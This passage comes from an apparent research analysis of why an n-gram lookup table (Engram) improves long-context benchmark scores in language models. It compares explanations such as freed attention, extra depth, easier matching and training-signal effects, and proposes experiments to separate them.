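where $o_t$ is the head's output, $x_t$ is the layer's normalised input at the current token, and $W_g$ is a learned matrix. The gate lets a head reduce its own output when it has found nothing useful, so the head no longer needs to put its weight on a sink. In a 15-billion-parameter MoE model, the share of attention on the first token fell from 46.7 to 4.8 percent.

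If attention weight were scarce, returning over 40 percent of it to the rest of the text should help a lot. Qiu and colleagues tested this on models trained on 3.5 trillion tokens and then on another 80 billion in sequences of 32,000 tokens. They measured RULER scores at that length, then extended the models to 128,000 tokens with YaRN, without further training.

| RULER score | Without gate | With gate |
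|---|---|---|
| 32K, before YaRN | 79.5 | 79.8 |
| 32K, after YaRN | 37.9 | 72.9 |
| 64K, after YaRN | 37.5 | 66.6 |
| 128K, after YaRN | 31.7 | 58.8 |

Before YaRN, the gate made almost no difference at 32,000 tokens, so the heads evidently hadn't lacked the attention weight that went to the first token. After YaRN, the model with the gate scored 35 points higher than the one without it at the same length, a larger gain than any of Engram's. Qiu and colleagues hypothesize that ordinary models rely on sinks to adjust their attention, and that sinks work poorly when the position encoding changes suddenly.

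The Engram comparison also used YaRN, which changes the position encoding. Engram's table identifies the last few tokens without using position encoding, so it might protect the model from that change. This is less likely because Cheng and colleagues trained both models for 5,000 steps after the change, which gave them time to adapt. With their settings, YaRN also leaves unchanged the rotary components that complete a turn in fewer than 128 tokens, which a head needs to find its immediate neighbours. Training both models on long texts from the start would remove this uncertainty.

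### Extra effective depth

A deeper model can carry out more sequential steps. Variable tracking should therefore gain most from depth, since each assignment in the chain may need another search. Multi-query retrieval should gain less, because the model writes its answers one at a time and can start a new search for each answer at a new position.

The gains came in the opposite order from the one the depth explanation predicts. Engram removed 81 percent of the baseline's errors in multi-query retrieval and 44 percent in variable tracking. The difference between the two gains in percentage points is well within the noise, so these results don't refute the depth explanation, but they don't support it either. The largest gain was in frequent-word extraction, which is also unexpected if extra depth caused the gains. The main evidence for the depth explanation is still the seven-layer shift in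 CKA, which could reflect stored facts rather than freed layers.

Qiu and colleagues trained two models without gates that give some idea of how much adding layers helps. Both had 1.7 billion parameters and were trained on 400 billion tokens, but one had 28 layers and the other had 48. The deeper model had 1.0 percent lower perplexity and scored 5.2 points higher on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K and 1.8 higher on MMLU, but 0.6 lower on HumanEval. Engram's table lowered perplexity by about 1.2 percent and raised scores by 2.2 points on GSM8K and 3.0 on both MMLU and HumanEval. The comparison is loose because the models and data differ, but it suggests that a table favors mathematics less than added layers do. Neither of the runs comparing depth included a long-context test.

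### Easier matching

With a table near the input, the vector at each position can encode the preceding tokens, so a later head can find a match in one step. If this explains the gains, they should be largest where the question and the text share exact wording. Oskin found extra attention after longer matches, and it barely changes when only tokens at least 65 positions back are counted. So more information about neighbouring tokens helps heads that search at some distance, at least within that study's 2,048-token passages.

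Multi-query retrieval fits this explanation well, because the model has to find several exact keys. Frequent-word extraction also fits if Engram makes each coded word easier to recognise when it returns. But multi-key retrieval should have been the clearest case, because its distractors have the same format as the needle, so the task seems to require a more precise match on the key.

Averaging the scores may hide a gain. *Token Sparse Attention* (2026) describes the standard RULER suite as 13 tasks in four categories, and three of them are multi-key tests. In the hardest of these, the keys and values are long random codes, so a model can find the right needle and still fail by miscopying its value. If most of the baseline's errors were copying errors, better matching would hardly raise the average. Cheng and colleagues used 14 subsets and report only the averages for eight groups, so the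 separate multi-key scores would be worth publishing.

Engram's second module could also improve matching. It is at layer 15 of 30, roughly the relative depth at which retrieval appears in other models, so it could supply information about neighbouring tokens directly to the keys of retrieval heads, even if it did not reduce the work of early layers.

### A changed training signal

A lookup table might also change what a model learns during training. If the table handles frequent phrases from the start, the remaining errors may train attention to use relevant distant text sooner. It could also delay that learning, as wide sliding windows do when they reduce the training pressure on full attention to retrieve distant text. Either effect should change how quickly long-range ability develops, and may fade with more training, as the benefit of short convolutions did in one small hybrid model.

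The Engram results are consistent with faster learning, since the Engram model was ahead well before the end of its pre-training, but neither model was trained long enough to show whether the gap would close. Faster learning also doesn't predict any particular pattern of results across tests unless we know which tokens the table removes from the training signal.

Work on agents, models that use tools over many turns, shows how much the training signal alone can do. *ACC* (Su, Fang and colleagues, 2026) turned 10,802 records of agents searching the web, fixing software and querying databases into long-context exercises. Ordinary training on such records teaches the model to produce the next action and provides no direct training signal on the tool results. The exercises put the original question and the scattered tool results in random order in one text of up to 128,000 tokens, and train the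 model to reason to the final answer.

This fine-tuning raised a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's score on MRCR with two or four needles from 50.2 to 68.3. On GraphWalks, where the model must follow links in a graph described in the text, the score rose from 69.9 to 77.5. The architecture stayed the same and no component took over local work, so the original network was evidently capable of much better long-range performance.

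Su and colleagues also trained models on the web searches alone.

| Training on web searches | MRCR | GraphWalks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.2 | 69.9 |
| Ordinary agent training | 42.2 | 57.9 |
| One long text with the question | 58.3 | 44.8 |
| The same, without distractor documents | 55.0 | 58.5 |

The second and third rows differ by 16 points on MRCR, although both use the same kind of records. This difference can't be attributed to the arrangement of the records alone, because the long exercises also include new written-out reasoning and distractor documents. In the third row, training raised MRCR by 8 points and lowered GraphWalks by 25, so an uneven profile like Engram's doesn't require a change in architecture.

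On GraphWalks, attention rose at both short and long distances. On MRCR, where the improvement was larger, it rose mainly at short distances, while attention to distant text stayed about the same. These short distances can still span many tokens, because Su and colleagues divided each text into 32 equal ranges of distance. In a text of 32,000 tokens, the nearest range covers about 1,000, far more than an n-gram. They examined only the three layers that changed most on each task, so attention in other layers may have changed differently.

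### The convolution, the second module and the optimiser

Engram's gains might come from its short convolution rather than its static lookup, because convolutions alone can improve long-range performance in small models. But removing the convolution barely changed Engram's loss, and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that DeepSeek later dropped it from the released model because the convolution's benefit did not justify the added complexity.

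The released model keeps two modules, again at the second and fifteenth layers, and splits 196 billion table parameters evenly between them. According to the report, this placement is meant to balance memory use across the machines that train different parts of the model. In both DeepSeek's and Qwen's ablations, spreading a fixed number of table parameters over two layers changed the loss by at most a few thousandths. However, none of these tests measured retrieval, so the module in the middle of the network could still matter more for RULER than for loss.

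Special optimiser settings seem less likely to explain the long-context gains, because tables evidently work with different optimisers. The table in the 27-billion-parameter comparison was trained with Adam, as was Qwen's, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash uses a momentum-based method followed by a balancing step. However, all three treat the table differently from most of the network, and the baseline without a table had no parameters treated this way.

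The gate is harder to dismiss, because removing it from Engram raised the loss considerably. In Qiu and colleagues' MoE model, attention gates with only 1.6 million parameters lowered perplexity from 6.03 to 5.79, while four extra experts with 400 million parameters lowered it only to 5.96. This result doesn't carry over directly, because those gates act on attention and Engram's acts on retrieved rows, but it shows that a small gating mechanism can improve a model more than a large number of extra parameters.

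### Synthetic tests and real documents

Part of the gain may come from the tests' content, since RULER's stock needle sentences and coded words suit a component that recognises short sequences. This explanation best fits the jump in frequent-word extraction, and it could hold even if the model is no better at combining distant facts.

Models without a lookup table can also gain much more on synthetic tests than on document tasks. When *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* removed position encoding from full attention in its larger hybrid, the average needle score at 16,000 tokens rose by 16 points, but the score on LongBench's document tasks rose only from 17.5 to 19.0. After further training at 32,000 tokens, the gains were 10 points on the needle tests and just over one point on LongBench. ACC added 18 points on MRCR, but only 0.3 to 1.5 points on four sets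 of questions about documents.

Engram's modest LongPPL improvement looks similar to its largest RULER gains, though their units are not comparable. The LongPPL improvement is on natural text, so RULER's make-up can't explain the whole benefit.

No single explanation predicts large gains in multi-query retrieval and frequent-word extraction but almost none in multi-key retrieval. A combination of two effects fits best. The first acts like further training, perhaps through easier matching or faster learning, and would improve the needle tests and variable tracking in the order observed. The second is better recognition of coded words, which would account for the gain in frequent-word extraction. Freed attention could also produce the first effect, but the scores don't favor it over the alternatives.

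### Experiments that would separate the explanations

Comparing the attention heads of Cheng and colleagues' two matched models remains the most direct test of freed attention, but nobody appears to have published such a comparison for a lookup table. The comparison should exclude attention sinks and count the last three tokens separately, because broad distance ranges would hide the work that an n-gram table could replace. ACC's results suggest measuring both nearby and distant attention, because scores can rise even when nearby attention increases.

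**A table for keys or values only.** An experimenter could keep the table's output $y_j$ out of the residual stream and add it only where an attention layer computes its keys, or only where it computes its values:

$$\begin{aligned}\text{keys only:}\quad & k_j = W_K(h_j + y_j), \quad v_j = W_V h_j\\ \text{values only:}\quad & k_j = W_K h_j, \quad v_j = W_V(h_j + y_j)\end{aligned}$$

Here $h_j$ is the layer's input at position $j$, and $W_K$ and $W_V$ produce the keys and values. The keys-only version should keep most of the gains if they come from easier matching, but lose most of them if they depend on having the assembled phrase in the residual stream. The values-only version would let heads copy a stored phrase without making it easier to find.

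In the closest existing experiment, Olsson and colleagues used "smeared keys", which add information about neighbouring tokens to the keys alone, and found that they improved in-context learning in small models. Qiu and colleagues gated keys and values separately and found a clear benefit only for values. But gating only rescales existing keys and values, without adding information about neighbouring tokens.

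A long-context test of Qwen's placement models should include the table at layer 10 as well as those at layers 2 and 25. If the models have 28 layers, a table at layer 10 is too late to relieve the layers that assemble words but early enough to improve the keys of retrieval heads in the middle of the network, while a table at layer 25 is too late to do either.

| Explanation | Table at layer 2 | Table at layer 10 | Table at layer 25 |
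|---|---|---|---|
| Relief of the early layers | Large RULER gain | Small gain | Little or none |
| Easier matching | Large gain | Large gain | Little or none |
| Better model overall | Similar gain | Similar gain | Similar gain |

Qwen has trained the models but reports only their loss and results on short benchmarks. Yang and colleagues tested retrieval with a table at different depths. Their results favour placing the table in the middle of the network, but they used small models and a different kind of table, and their needle-in-a-haystack tests were unstable.

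If Engram is worth seven layers, a 37-layer baseline with narrower layers and the same total and active parameters should show a similar pattern of RULER gains. Qiu and colleagues' depth comparison covers only short tests. So does Zheng and colleagues' experiment, in which they removed a layer from the model with the table instead of adding layers to the one without. If a deeper baseline improved on variable tracking but not on frequent-word extraction, that would suggest depth accounts for only part of the gain.

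### Explanations against the evidence

| Explanation | Evidence for | Evidence against | Separating experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freed attention | Multi-query retrieval and variable tracking improve | Multi-key retrieval hardly improves; Lngram's advantage is smaller at long lengths | Attention distances in matched models: no published run |
| Better model overall | More pre-training improves four tests in the same order | Engram is ahead on several tests even with a higher loss | Long-context scores for earlier baseline versions: not reported |
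| Extra effective depth | CKA shift; better reasoning scores | Variable tracking does not gain most; a table at layer 25 lowers loss as much as one at layer 2 | Deeper baseline: run on short tests only |
| Easier matching | Longer exact matches attract more attention; multi-query retrieval improves | Multi-key retrieval hardly improves, unless copying errors hide the gain | Table for keys or values only: run only in a simpler form, as smeared keys |
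| Changed training signal | Engram is ahead after fewer steps; ACC brings large gains through training alone | Predicts no particular pattern across tests | Much longer training of matched models: run for short convolutions, not for tables |
| Side features | The main comparison changes all of them at once; the gate matters for loss | DeepSeek dropped the convolution; tables work with several optimisers | Removing each feature: run for some features, on loss only |
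| Make-up of the tests | Frequent-word extraction gains most; similar changes help documents much less | LongPPL on natural text also improves | Reworded needles and single-token code words: no published run |
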